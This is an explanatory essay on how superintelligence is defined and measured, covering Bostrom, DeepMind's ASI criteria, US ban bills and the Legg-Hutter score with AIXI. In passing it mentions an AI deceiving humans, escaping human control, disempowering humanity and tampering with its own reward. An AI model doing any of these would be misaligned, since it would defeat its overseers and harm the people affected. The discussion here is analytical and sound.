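# Superintelligence: Definitions, Routes and Degrees

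## What does "superintelligence" mean?

The best-known definition comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, an intellect counts as a superintelligence if it "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". Such an intellect could in principle be a computer program, an altered human brain, or perhaps even a large network of minds. Most people who use the word today mean a machine, which is usually called artificial superintelligence, or ASI.

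For decades, superintelligence was discussed mainly by a few academics and in science fiction. In the 2020s, companies made it a goal. Ilya Sutskever, formerly chief scientist of OpenAI, co-founded a startup called Safe Superintelligence in 2024, and Meta opened its Superintelligence Labs a year later. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), describes human-level AI as a concrete target for the next decade at many of the largest AI organisations and concentrates on what might come after it. People who use the word "superintelligence" still disagree about which systems would qualify, partly because they disagree about what "intelligence" means.

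### Intelligence as performance

In this literature, intelligence means how well a system performs cognitive tasks, such as proving a theorem or guessing what a stranger wants. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) describe general intelligence as a capacity for using information to reach many different goals in many different environments. On that account, it comes in degrees, since even a very simple system can reach some goals in some environments and no finite system can reach every goal in every environment. They also doubt that anyone can combine so many goals and environments into a single score without making arbitrary choices.

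The habit of judging a mind by what it does owes much to Alan Turing. According to I. J. Good's *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), Turing put metaphysics aside and defined thinking as the ability to answer questions in a human-like way over a teleprinter. Good, a statistician and former colleague of Turing's, treated motivation similarly. Some people objected that machines cannot have proper motives because they feel no pleasure or pain. Good replied that a homing missile already behaves as if it had a motive, and that machines might turn out to feel pleasure and pain.

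In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) explicitly leaves open whether a superintelligence has subjective experiences and whether it is a digital computer, a set of networked computers, cultured brain tissue or something else. This neutrality suits anyone who mainly wants to predict effects, since a machine can design a new drug whether or not it feels anything. For ethics, however, it matters whether the machine can suffer. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) had already asked whether a machine could feel pain, especially one with chemical artificial neurons, and whether its owners should dismantle it once it became obsolete.

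Not everyone separates performance from consciousness so clearly. In *Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge wrote of superhumanly intelligent computers that are "awake" and of networks that may "wake up". However, his argument that progress would speed up requires only that machines outthink people.

Defining intelligence by performance also has a drawback. James Fodor complains in *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* that Bostrom's book devotes no substantial space to what intelligence is and uses three quite different conceptions of it. I think this problem is serious, but only when a writer uses the word to explain something rather than just as a label.

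If "intelligent" only means that a system does well at many tasks, then its intelligence cannot be the reason to expect it to succeed at a task nobody has tried.

### Narrow AI, AGI and superintelligence

In 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. It does not count as a superintelligence, because it could only play chess. Chilson and Schwitzgebel treat it as a prime example of narrow AI, meaning a system that performs a fixed set of tasks in one domain, however well. They observe that even the cleverest chess program could not find its way to city hall. For the same reason, Genewein and colleagues exclude two later systems: AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. AlphaFold is very useful to biologists, so being useful is apparently not enough to make a system a superintelligence.

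Chess also shows how performance can mislead. Good valued chess programs because they shed light on artificial intelligence without being too difficult to write. But he worried that a machine might sometimes beat a grandmaster using only a stored opening trap, which he called "a hollow victory". He proposed shuffling the pieces on the back rank before each game, so that memorised openings would be worthless but the general principles of chess would still apply.

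Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs about as well as a human across most cognitive tasks. Authors differ on which human to use for comparison. Genewein and colleagues use the median human, and reserve the term artificial superintelligence (ASI) for a system with superhuman abilities across virtually all tasks and domains of human interest. Comparing AI to humans is partly a matter of convenience. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who holds that general intelligence is not intrinsically tied to humans, and they add that apes presumably have it too, even though they are bad at human tasks such as spelling.

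AI systems improve unevenly, so they may not pass through narrow AI, AGI and superintelligence as separate stages. Current models already outperform people in many respects, and Genewein and colleagues therefore expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks. The philosopher Susan Schneider, whose critique Chilson and Schwitzgebel develop, denies that strict AGI has to come before superintelligence. By strict AGI she means a system whose behaviour on ordinary cognitive tasks is indistinguishable from a normal human's. A machine could be far better than people at some tasks and worse at others until its last weaknesses disappeared, without ever resembling a normal human.

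### From Good's machine to Bostrom's intellect

Good called his version an "ultraintelligent machine", one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because machine design is one of those activities, he argued that such a machine would design still better ones in an "intelligence explosion". That argument requires superiority only at machine design, so his definition is stricter than the argument needs. Good also suggested that some whales might be ultraintelligent, after citing an estimate that a whale's brain has about three times as many neurons as a human's.

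In a paper written in 1997 and revised in 1998, Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". Where the earlier definition had "machine", this one has "intellect", which includes biological brains, and "practically every" replaces "all", so a single odd weakness no longer disqualifies a candidate. The fields he named include general wisdom and social skills, which the earlier phrase "intellectual activities" does not immediately suggest. A system that was brilliant at proving theorems but did not understand people would therefore have trouble qualifying.

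Bostrom added that companies and the scientific community are not superintelligences. They can do things no individual can, but they are not intellects, and in many fields they perform much worse than one brain. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community. Later usage is looser. Genewein and colleagues mention in passing "superintelligent social and organizational entities" made up of humans, even though their definition of ASI requires it to outperform large groups of human experts.

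The line between one intellect and many is harder to draw for machines. Genewein and colleagues allow a single ASI to consist of millions of instances running in parallel. Good had already noted in 1962 that once machines communicated tightly with one another, whether to count them as one or several would be "a matter of definition".

The book's 2014 definition, as given in Katja Grace's *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* (2014), changes the wording again. It replaces "smarter" with "cognitive performance", which ties the definition more explicitly to what a system can do. It also replaces the list of fields with "domains of interest", without specifying whose, and "the best human brains" with "humans". Read literally, that last change makes the definition much easier to meet, because an intellect could greatly exceed ordinary people in every domain and still perform worse than the specialists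 in each.

Bostrom probably did not intend this. Elsewhere the same book requires superintelligences to "greatly outperform the best current human minds" across many very general domains of thought. The computer scientist Yorick Wilks (2019), who quotes this version in a lecture for Gresham College, notes that Bostrom concedes its vagueness, and explains that it needs the "many domains" because computers have long outperformed people in narrow ones, from arithmetic to chess. The second wording restores the comparison with the best human minds, and the word "current" keeps the standard from rising as people enhance themselves. But it requires superiority in only "many" domains, not "virtually all", so a system that was superb at most general tasks and poor at several could meet this 2014 definition and fail the other.

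### The routes that writers have named

Bostrom's definitions do not specify how to build a superintelligence, so they allow very different routes. Good expected machines to reach superintelligence, but he thought that if machine intelligence had a ceiling, the main hope of explosive progress would lie in specially bred men and women. Vinge named four routes. He grouped networks and human–computer interfaces under "Intelligence Amplification", which means building up from human minds instead of building one from scratch, and he distinguished a mind that is only faster from one that is different in kind. Grace's summary of Bostrom's 2014 book lists its five routes, and her post for the following week, *SRG 4*, describes the last of them as well-organised networks of intelligent agents. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) starts from a world that already has AGI, and all four of its routes rely on machines.

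| Kind of route | Vinge, 1993 | Bostrom, 2014 | Genewein and colleagues, 2026 (from AGI onward) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building a machine mind | Superhumanly intelligent computers | Artificial intelligence | More computing power, larger models and more data; new kinds of algorithm; recursive improvement |
| Copying a brain | – | Whole brain emulation | – |
| Improving the brain biologically | Biological improvement of human intellect | Biological cognition | – |
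| Joining a person to a computer | Intimate computer–human interfaces | Brain–computer interfaces | – |
| Combining many minds | Large computer networks and their users | Networks and organisations | Groups of AGI agents |

Whole brain emulation means scanning a particular brain in great detail and running a working model of it on a computer. Recursive improvement means AI speeding up the research that produces better AI, which then speeds up the research further.

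Vinge saw the variety of routes as one more reason to be confident that greater-than-human intelligence would arrive, and Bostrom reasons similarly in his book. This reasoning holds only to the extent that the routes can fail independently. Vinge wrote that three of his four routes depend on better computer hardware, so a long stall in hardware would have delayed all three.

### Comparison class, range of tasks and margin

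Deciding whether a system is superintelligent, whatever route produced it, requires specifying whom it must outperform (the comparison class), at which tasks, and by how much. Suppose a system performs only as well as a human expert in every field. No one person is an expert in everything, so the system surpasses every individual overall, but a panel with one specialist per field would match it. Genewein and colleagues grant that a system at expert level across a broad set of tasks is arguably a form of superintelligence, and place it between their definitions of AGI and ASI.

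The chess program does not qualify as superintelligent because its range of tasks is too narrow. The choice of tasks can also make a definition favour one kind of mind without this being obvious. Recognising objects in a cluttered room takes very complex processing, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that this ability belongs in the same construct as solving verbal puzzles. They also point out that leaving vision out would exclude a large part of most people's cognition. The phrase "domains of interest" does not settle which abilities count, so anyone applying the definition has to choose.

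Neither Good nor Bostrom put a number on how much a superintelligence must surpass humans. Good wrote "far", and Bostrom wrote "much" in the 1990s and "greatly" in 2014. A program that scores a few points higher than the best mathematicians on a test has surpassed them, but hardly by far. Genewein and colleagues do give a figure for speed. Their ASI would outperform very large groups of experts and finish the same work in perhaps a tenth of the time or less.

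## Better than whom, at which tasks and by how much?

A definition of superintelligence depends on who the system is compared with, which tasks count and how much better it must be. It also depends on how long the humans may work and which tools they may use, though these two choices often go unmentioned. Changing any of the five can move the threshold a long way.

If a system is said to prove theorems better than humans, "humans" could mean the median adult, the best living mathematician, or several thousand mathematicians who divide up the work and check one another's proofs. The median adult can prove very little, so a system could beat that adult and still know less than a second-year mathematics student. Beating the best mathematician is much harder, and beating the group is harder still.

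More careful definitions can still leave the comparison group unclear. The *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, which it describes as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". This could mean outperforming each person separately or all of them working together. Bostrom's 2014 phrase "the cognitive performance of humans" also allows both readings.

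Writers also differ on how many exceptions they allow. Miotti's *The AI Ban We Need* refers to AI that outperforms humans "across all cognitive tasks", which allows none. "Virtually all" and "essentially all" allow a few, and "most" allows almost half. On a list of 1,000 tasks, "most" means at least 501, but nobody has settled whether "virtually all" means 950 or 999.

The count also depends on who draws up the list. Mathematics could be one entry or forty, and a system that was excellent at mathematics but bad at dealing with people would do much better on the list with forty. Two American bills refer to "domains or tasks", which could mean a few broad areas or many small jobs.

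Some of this vagueness is unavoidable. A competent adult never loses at noughts and crosses, so no machine can greatly exceed that adult at the game. If a definition required a large margin at every task, nothing could satisfy it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares allow for this in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They define a superintelligence as a mind much more capable than any human at almost every problem of predicting or steering events, excluding problems on which humans have little room to improve.

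A margin also needs a unit. Test scores are a poor one near the top of the scale, because if an expert scores 98%, a machine can score at most two points higher, however much better it is. The number of people needed to match the machine, or the time they would take, has no such ceiling.

A large margin across many domains may not be what matters in practice. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, a page in the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, argues that strong superiority on only one or two dimensions "may suffice for a decisive advantage". Its example is the Spanish conquistadors, whose brains were no different from those of the people they conquered. The example is weaker than it looks, since the conquistadors owed much of their success to epidemics and local allies. But the general point seems right. A system could fail to meet every broad definition of superintelligence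 and still be extremely dangerous, for example because it was far better than anyone at breaking into computers.

A time limit can favour the machine or the human, depending on its length. Genewein and colleagues note that today's language models can take in several books in seconds, so over an hour a historian has little chance of keeping up. Over ten years, the historian can search archives, learn a language and train students. A machine that could not learn from its own work in the same way might outperform the historian over an hour but not over ten years.

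Tools create a harder problem, because they keep improving. A person with a library and a computer outperforms the same person without them, and a person with a good AI model may do better still. Genewein and colleagues therefore call the human performance threshold "a moving target".

### DeepMind's hypothetical experts

Their own characterisation of ASI, which they call informal, addresses all of these choices. At a minimum, an ASI must reliably outperform imaginary groups of experts at virtually all tasks. Each group has tens of thousands of well-coordinated members who work on a single problem for 10 years, using the technology and "cultural artifacts" (textbooks, for instance) available in 2010. The ASI would also do the same work faster, "say by a factor of 10 or more".

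This is a very high bar. Even a group of 10,000 people would work 100,000 person-years on its one problem, and the machine would have about a year to do better. Genewein and colleagues compare the groups to entire specialised research fields or large corporations.

They chose to compare ASI with groups rather than individuals partly to avoid deciding whether millions of running instances count as one mind or a crowd. Their ASI resembles the top level of an earlier scale by Morris and colleagues, but that scale compares a system with individual experts.

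Genewein and colleagues compare the system with an idealised human "collective", a large, well-coordinated group drawn from the whole human population. The standard is the best that this group could achieve, whether through its best individual or through a team of the ideal size. For a task that committees do badly, such as writing a sonnet, the machine therefore has to beat the best available poet rather than a committee of poets. Real organisations coordinate much less well than the idealised group, so a system could surpass every existing company and laboratory and still fall short of the standard.

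On the other hand, humanity can assemble larger groups than these. The Apollo programme employed about 400,000 people at its peak, though most of them were not researchers. A system could meet DeepMind's standard without being able to outdo a whole civilisation working towards a single goal.

The 2010 date is meant to block a loophole. If the human experts could use any technology they invented, they could cure a disease by building an ASI and having it find the cure. Humans would then reach ASI level on any task, and no machine could count as surpassing them. Genewein and colleagues consider this "clearly against the spirit" of the term. The date keeps the experts from using today's AI, and the ten-year limit is meant to leave them too little time to build an ASI themselves.

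That last step relies on a judgement about what ten years of work could achieve, and history offers some support for it. Between 2010 and 2020, the real field of AI progressed from programs that struggled to label photographs to GPT-3, a language model that could write fluent paragraphs. It did not produce ASI, even though the rest of the world kept improving the chips it used. If the experts had twenty-five years instead of ten, the loophole might reopen.

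Freezing the date also favors the machine. A machine built in 2026 can draw on everything people have learned since 2010. For example, scientists first showed how to use CRISPR as a programmable gene-editing tool in 2012. If the task is to design a treatment that depends on it, the experts have to discover a technique that the machine already has. Part of the machine's lead then comes from later human science, and this part will grow with each year after 2010. A fairer contest might give both sides access to the same knowledge and withhold only AI from the humans.

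Genewein and colleagues also considered a different definition, under which a system is an ASI if it performs virtually the same alone as it does with a large group of humans. They call this "human obsolescence". In medical diagnosis, one would compare the system's own diagnoses with those it made together with a large team of doctors. The system would qualify if human help made virtually no difference in diagnosis or in almost any other field.

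They rejected this version for two reasons. First, it sets the bar higher, perhaps much higher, because people working with a powerful AI might keep adding something useful long after the AI alone had overtaken whole research fields. Second, they thought it invites the mistaken conclusion that humans would be obsolete once they could add no cognitive work. Humans would still be needed to use the system for things that humans find worthwhile.

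The second reason is mainly an objection to the name. The criterion itself has advantages, since it needs no cut-off date and lets the humans use the newest tools. It is also easier to test, at least on a small scale. An evaluator can compare a system's results with and without a team of experts, whereas nobody can assemble tens of thousands of experts and withhold everything invented since 2010 from them.

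### How companies, campaigners and legislators use the word

People who want to build superintelligence, or to ban it, have mostly chosen looser wording. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI uses "AGI" for systems that work with a high degree of autonomy and "outperform humans at most economically valuable work", but it does not define superintelligence there. In a 2023 post on governing superintelligence, the company's leaders described it as future AI dramatically more capable than even AGI, so the threshold depends on where AGI ends. The same post suggested that within ten years AI might exceed expert skill in most domains and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations, which is closer to DeepMind's picture. More recent company labels, such as Meta's "personal superintelligence" and Microsoft's "humanist superintelligence", mostly describe the technology's purpose.

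In politics, "superintelligence" can mean any AI, however limited. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that President Trump told the UN General Assembly he would call AI "superintelligence" because the word "artificial" "makes it sound fake".

The *Statement on Superintelligence* avoids most of these difficulties by keeping its demand separate from its description of superintelligence. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that the work will be safe and controllable and the public strongly supports it. The phrase about outperforming all humans appears only in a paragraph of context, which describes what leading AI companies are aiming for. People could therefore sign without agreeing on exactly where superintelligence begins.

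The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a U.S. Senate bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, applies the term "artificial superintelligence" to AI that has three characteristics or "can easily be modified" to have them. The AI must enable a device or software to work autonomously for long stretches in open-ended environments and to "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains or tasks". It must also give the device or software at least the potential to change its own functions in ways that could plausibly escape human control.

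The cognitive requirement is surprisingly weak. Equalling humans is enough, "most" replaces "virtually all", and the senators did not specify which humans. If they meant the median adult, this part of the definition roughly matches what Genewein and colleagues call AGI.

The other two characteristics narrow the definition further, but they have little to do with how clever a system is. A brilliant system that could only answer questions, and could not act or alter itself, could be a superintelligence under Bostrom's definition but could not be one under the bill. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) make a similar addition in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, where ASI surpasses human beings in virtually all domains and "can potentially set its own goals". Such additions make sense if the main worry is losing control of the system, but they also mean that two people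 can agree about how capable a system is and still disagree about whether it is superintelligent.

By September 2026, both the US and the UK had bills to ban superintelligent AI, according to *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026). The American bill came from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. In their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a system qualifies as superintelligent if it either matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks" or is capable of planning and executing "the disempowerment of humanity".

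The wording of the bill they introduced on 23 September seems stricter. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, describes its first test as beating human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks. The Associated Press's Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, also describes a system that "exceeds human cognitive ability". On these accounts, a system that only equalled people would pass the first test in the summary but not the one in the bill. Replacing "broad range" with "most" also makes the test harder to meet, because a broad range could be far less than half of all domains.

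### One invented system, nine definitions

Imagine a system called Solo that does far better than the best individual expert in every field of cognitive work. But 10,000 researchers who spend a decade on one hard problem in their own field usually get further than Solo does. Running more copies of Solo does not help, because they all make the same mistakes.

| Definition | Does Solo meet it? | Why |
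|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | Yes | It far surpasses any one person, "however clever" |
| Bostrom, 1998 | Yes | It is much smarter than the best human brains taken singly |
| Bostrom, 2014 | Probably | "Humans" most naturally means individuals |
| *Statement on Superintelligence* | Unclear | "All humans" could mean each person or everyone together |
| O'Neill and colleagues | Perhaps | It would also need the potential to set its own goals |
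| Genewein and colleagues, ASI | No | A research field beats it |
| Genewein and colleagues, rejected version | No | A research field would improve on its work |
| U.S. Senate bill of 2025 | Perhaps | It would also need autonomy and the potential to modify itself |
| Sanders and Casar, summary | Yes | It exceeds humans across a broad range of tasks |

Bostrom's earlier remarks support the individual reading of his 2014 definition. In the 1990s he denied that the scientific community was an intellect, so if Solo lost to it, that would not show that Solo was inferior to any intellect.

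Solo would change the world whichever answer one prefers, because anyone with access could consult something better than the leading specialist on any subject. But people also expect superintelligence to do things like solve in months the problems that have occupied whole sciences for decades. It would be strange to expect that of Solo, which by assumption is still less capable than those sciences as a whole.

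The result also changes if copies of Solo can work together productively. Ten thousand of them might beat the research field, and Solo would then pass DeepMind's test without any single copy becoming smarter. The same program could therefore be an ASI in a large data centre but not in a small one. Anyone who applies a group standard to machines has to specify how much hardware the machine may use, just as Genewein and colleagues specified how many people it has to beat.

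A much weaker system might equal the median adult at 60% of cognitive tasks and be useless at the rest. It would satisfy the cognitive part of the 2025 bill, if the median adult is the right comparison, and arguably the first test in Sanders and Casar's summary, but it would fall far short of the other definitions.

### Does a legal threshold need a test?

Genewein and colleagues treat intelligence as a continuum, so they accept vague boundaries. They need only rough descriptions of AGI and ASI and a significant gap between the two, which is reasonable for a report about possible routes from one to the other.

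A criminal law is different, because American courts can strike it down if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids. Under the Sanders–Casar bill, individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years, yet "most domains or tasks" gives an engineer little guidance. A company also has to decide whether a training run is legal before starting it, but it can only find out how the system compares with humans once there is a system to test.

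One reply is to regulate something easier to measure. Developers can estimate in advance how many arithmetic operations a training run will take. The 2025 bill requires developers of systems trained with more than 10^26 operations to take part in a federal testing programme, whether or not anyone considers those systems superintelligent. The bill's vague definition of superintelligence does little harm, because it affects only what the programme studies, including whether systems might reach that level and what the government could do about it, up to nationalisation. Stan reports that the Sanders–Casar bill uses a similar threshold of 10^25 operations for its temporary pause on advanced AI. That bill's permanent ban still depends on the definition of superintelligence.

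A well-known weakness of counting operations is that better algorithms need fewer of them. Genewein and colleagues estimate that algorithmic progress cuts the computing power needed for a given level of performance by a factor of about three each year. After two years, a developer could get the same performance with roughly a ninth of the operations, so the tenfold difference between the two bills' thresholds amounts to only about two years of progress. The 2025 bill lets the Secretary of Energy propose a new definition of an advanced system, but both houses of Congress would have to approve it, which might well take too long.

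Another reply is to ban systems that show specific warning signs. The Sanders–Casar bill prohibits systems with any of six "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call, these include the ability to deceive humans, to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to modify the system's own functions. An evaluator can test for such abilities one at a time, without deciding what counts as a domain.

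In Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), Del Schlangen objects that this list would outlaw existing models. One prohibited trait is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because the company used AI in its own research. Schlangen accepts that it is debatable whether a doubling counts as "greatly". But "automate" has no such qualifier, and the sponsors had claimed in their own press release that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI".

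By Schlangen's account, the bill would also forbid anyone to possess or fund a system with one of the traits. That goes well beyond a pause, so the sponsors would only partly meet the objection by answering that they want to halt work on the most advanced models anyway. The list also leaves the vagueness in place, because the bill describes a precursor as a characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. A poker program, for example, deceives humans whenever it bluffs, and the natural reason to exempt it is that this bluffing could not lead to superintelligence. To make that argument, a court would need some idea of what superintelligence is.

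The bill's other test, the ability to disempower humanity, does not involve comparison with human performance. It would cover the system that Yudkowsky and Soares's supplement warns about, which has a decisive advantage in only one or two areas. This ability is also the hardest to confirm, since nobody could safely let a system demonstrate it. Evaluators would have to infer it from smaller abilities, and they would disagree about how to do so.

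Finally, a legislator can leave the details to someone else. Courts routinely apply imprecise standards such as "reasonable care", and regulators often fill in what a statute leaves open. Sanders and Casar propose a new federal department with a board of expert advisers. But "reasonable care" acquired its meaning through many past cases, and there are none for superintelligence. If the sponsors are right about the danger, a system wrongly let through could do too much harm for regulators to learn from the mistake.

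This helps explain why the bills set a much lower threshold than DeepMind does. A ban that applied only to systems that had beaten tens of thousands of experts could not apply until somebody had built one.

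## Can intelligence beyond the human level be measured on one scale?

All the definitions so far compare a system with people. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a measure that does not mention people. They condensed definitions of intelligence from psychology and AI research into "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" and turned that phrase into a formula. The formula gives any agent a number between 0 and 1, now known as the Legg-Hutter score. Genewein and colleagues, who include both Legg and Hutter, use this score to support their view that AGI and ASI lie on a continuum.

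### How the score works

In this theory, an environment is a world together with a goal. The agent acts, the environment returns an observation and a reward, and the cycle repeats. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a player guesses how many heads two coins will show and keeps the coins after a correct guess. The player should always guess one head if the coins are fair, but a good player will notice after a while if they are heavily biased and change the guess. Legg and Hutter judge an agent by the total reward it can expect, and they include only environments in which this total cannot exceed 1.

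The score of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ. K(μ), the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a very short program can print it, while a long random string has no description much shorter than itself. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight.

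There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simple ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Most people asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10, although a more complicated formula also fits these numbers and gives 58. Agents that expect simple patterns tend to score well, as Legg and Hutter intended.

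Suppose there were only three environments, whose shortest programs were one, two and three bits long.

| Environment | Weight | Human's reward | Machine's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin game | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Maze | 0.25 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Card game | 0.125 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Weighted total | | 0.60 | 0.675 |

The human's total is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.125 × 0.4 = 0.60. The machine's total is 0.675, so it ranks higher although it is worse in the maze. Its lead in the coin game cancels its deficit in the maze, so the whole difference in totals comes from the card game.

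### AIXI, the agent with the highest score

Hutter had already described an agent, AIXI, that maximises this score. AIXI starts by treating every computable environment as one it might be in, and gives simpler environments a higher probability. After each observation, it raises the probability of the environments that predicted the observation well and lowers the rest. It then takes the action that leads to the most long-run reward on average across all the environments that remain possible.

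AIXI does not get the most reward in every environment, but Genewein and colleagues say that no other agent has a higher expected reward on average, given AIXI's starting probabilities. An agent that already knows its surroundings can get more reward there than AIXI. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) gives the example of a self-driving car, which nobody would want AIXI to drive because AIXI would start with no knowledge of roads. Genewein and colleagues reasonably answer that AIXI is a learning method, so one should compare it with a trained system only after giving it the same training data.

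The theory therefore supports a continuum of intelligence with an upper limit. Legg and Hutter also show that the score ranks simple agents in a sensible order. An agent that acts at random scores near the bottom. A program that records which actions brought rewards scores higher, and one that also plans two steps ahead scores higher still. Deep Blue ranks below both programs because it can only play chess.

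But they admit that it is usually hard to establish which of two more complex agents scores higher, and they do not know where humans fall on the scale. Much of the human brain is specialised for processing input from the human senses, so they wonder whether people would score much higher than some machine-learning algorithms. Without knowing where humans fall, we cannot use the scale to tell how much room there is above the human level.

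### An ideal that no computer can run

No program can compute K for every environment, so nobody can calculate the score or build AIXI. Legg and Hutter reply that a definition does not also have to be a test. For example, mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no significant regularity of any kind. Nobody can check for every possible regularity, but statisticians can check for many. Similarly, one could test an agent in a large sample of randomly generated environments and replace K with a computable measure that also counts running time. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, tried to turn the definition into a practical test.

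I think this reply succeeds for the definition but is less useful for prediction. Genewein and colleagues describe algorithms that approach AIXI as they get more computing power, but the brute-force versions need very rapidly increasing amounts of it to improve steadily. They compare the theory to thermodynamics, since knowing thermodynamics does not immediately enable anyone to build a modern engine.

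Another difficulty is that AIXI stands outside the world it acts on. It considers only computable environments, and since AIXI is not computable, none of them can contain it or another agent like it. A real AI system runs on a computer that someone can switch off, and it may have to deal with copies of itself. It might also tamper with its own reward. Legg and Hutter concede that their framework becomes meaningless if the agent fully controls its reward, because the perfect agent could give itself the maximum forever. Genewein and colleagues cite a 2025 extension by Meulemans and colleagues in which agents can reason about themselves as part of the environment and about other universal agents.

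### The choice of reference machine

A program's length depends on the language it is written in, so defining K requires choosing a reference machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. Any such machine can imitate any other using a translation program of fixed length, so changing the machine changes K by at most a fixed number of bits. Genewein and colleagues note that many people therefore consider the choice irrelevant in the limit, but add that it may matter in practice.

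The choice of reference machine matters even in the toy case. Suppose that on another reference machine the program for the coin game takes two bits, the maze one and the card game four. No program's length has changed by more than one bit, but the weights are now 0.25, 0.5 and 0.0625. The human scores 0.525 and the machine 0.4875, so the human ranks higher.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that the choice of reference machine can move an agent's score almost to either end of the scale. Any computable way of behaving, including doing nothing, scores arbitrarily close to the maximum on some reference machine. AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum if it is built with one machine and scored with another.

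Their proof uses what they call a dogmatic prior. They choose a fixed way of behaving and a reference machine that makes one threat very probable from the start: any agent that deviates will never get reward again. As long as AIXI expects a modest reward for obeying, it obeys, and so it never discovers that the threat was empty. The reference machine can still be good at imitating normal ones. If AIXI obeys whenever it expects more than 1% of the maximum reward, the translation program needs only about seven bits.

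Legg and Hutter expected the choice among simple reference machines to make little difference for highly intelligent agents. They may well be right, since nobody would choose a dogmatic machine except to prove a theorem. But researchers have not found a principled way to exclude such machines. Leike and Hutter point out that one can require a short translation to and from some standard machine, but then someone has to choose the standard. I would trust the score to separate a superintelligence from a thermostat, but not to separate two agents as closely matched as the ones in the table.

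### Most computable tasks matter to no one

The score also gives almost no weight to the tasks people care about. An environment described by a 1,000-bit program has a weight of about 10^−301. That program is only 125 bytes long, shorter than many text messages. A simulation of a hospital would almost certainly need a far longer program and so have even less weight. Even a billion 1,000-bit tasks together would contribute less than 10^−290 to the total. A machine could cure every disease and run every company better than people do, and its score would barely rise unless the same abilities also helped it in a vast range of other environments.

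The economists Dominitz and Manski (2025) also reject the reason for favouring simple environments. In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, they say they know of no serious foundation for the belief that simpler environments are more likely to be true. They observe that simple and complex things coexist throughout nature, as when molecules combine into cells and cells into animals. They also stress that averaging with chosen probabilities is only one reasonable way to compare options under uncertainty. Another is to judge each option by its worst result. The human and the machine in the table would then tie, since each has a worst result of 0.4.

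Genewein and colleagues reply that they use the score to understand what happens as one judges systems on larger and larger classes of tasks, not as a literal measure. They suggest that anyone who finds "all computable tasks" too broad could restrict the set to tasks of current and future human interest, or give those tasks more weight. A strict restriction would invalidate many of AIXI's guarantees. Adding weight is less drastic, and one can do it by choosing a reference machine on which the interesting environments have short programs. The dependence on the reference machine, which looked like a defect, then becomes useful. But somebody has to decide which tasks are interesting, and much of the formula's appeal was that it avoided that decision.

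### Does an upper limit rule out an intelligence explosion?

Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, considers whether a maximum level of intelligence would make an intelligence explosion impossible. It would in a world that consisted only of noughts and crosses, because a faster computer would only play the same perfect moves sooner. Chess also has a perfect strategy, but finding it by searching every line of play to the end would take far too much computation, so players can keep improving without ever reaching perfect play.

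Hutter then imagines a chess program whose intelligence, I, rises steadily towards 1, which stands for perfect play. On this scale there is no intelligence explosion. If intelligence is measured as 1/(1 − I) instead, the program's score rises from 10 to 100 as I goes from 0.9 to 0.99, and reaches infinity at perfect play, although the program makes the same moves. Hutter finds the original scale more plausible, because a step of 0.001 on it is always a tiny improvement.

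Small differences in score near the maximum may still matter a great deal. Hutter suggests that in a society of agents close to the maximum, a minute advantage might decide who survives or holds power, much as split seconds decide a race. Similarly, if one self-driving car completes 99% of its trips without a crash and another completes 99.99%, they differ by less than 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the first crashes a hundred times as often.

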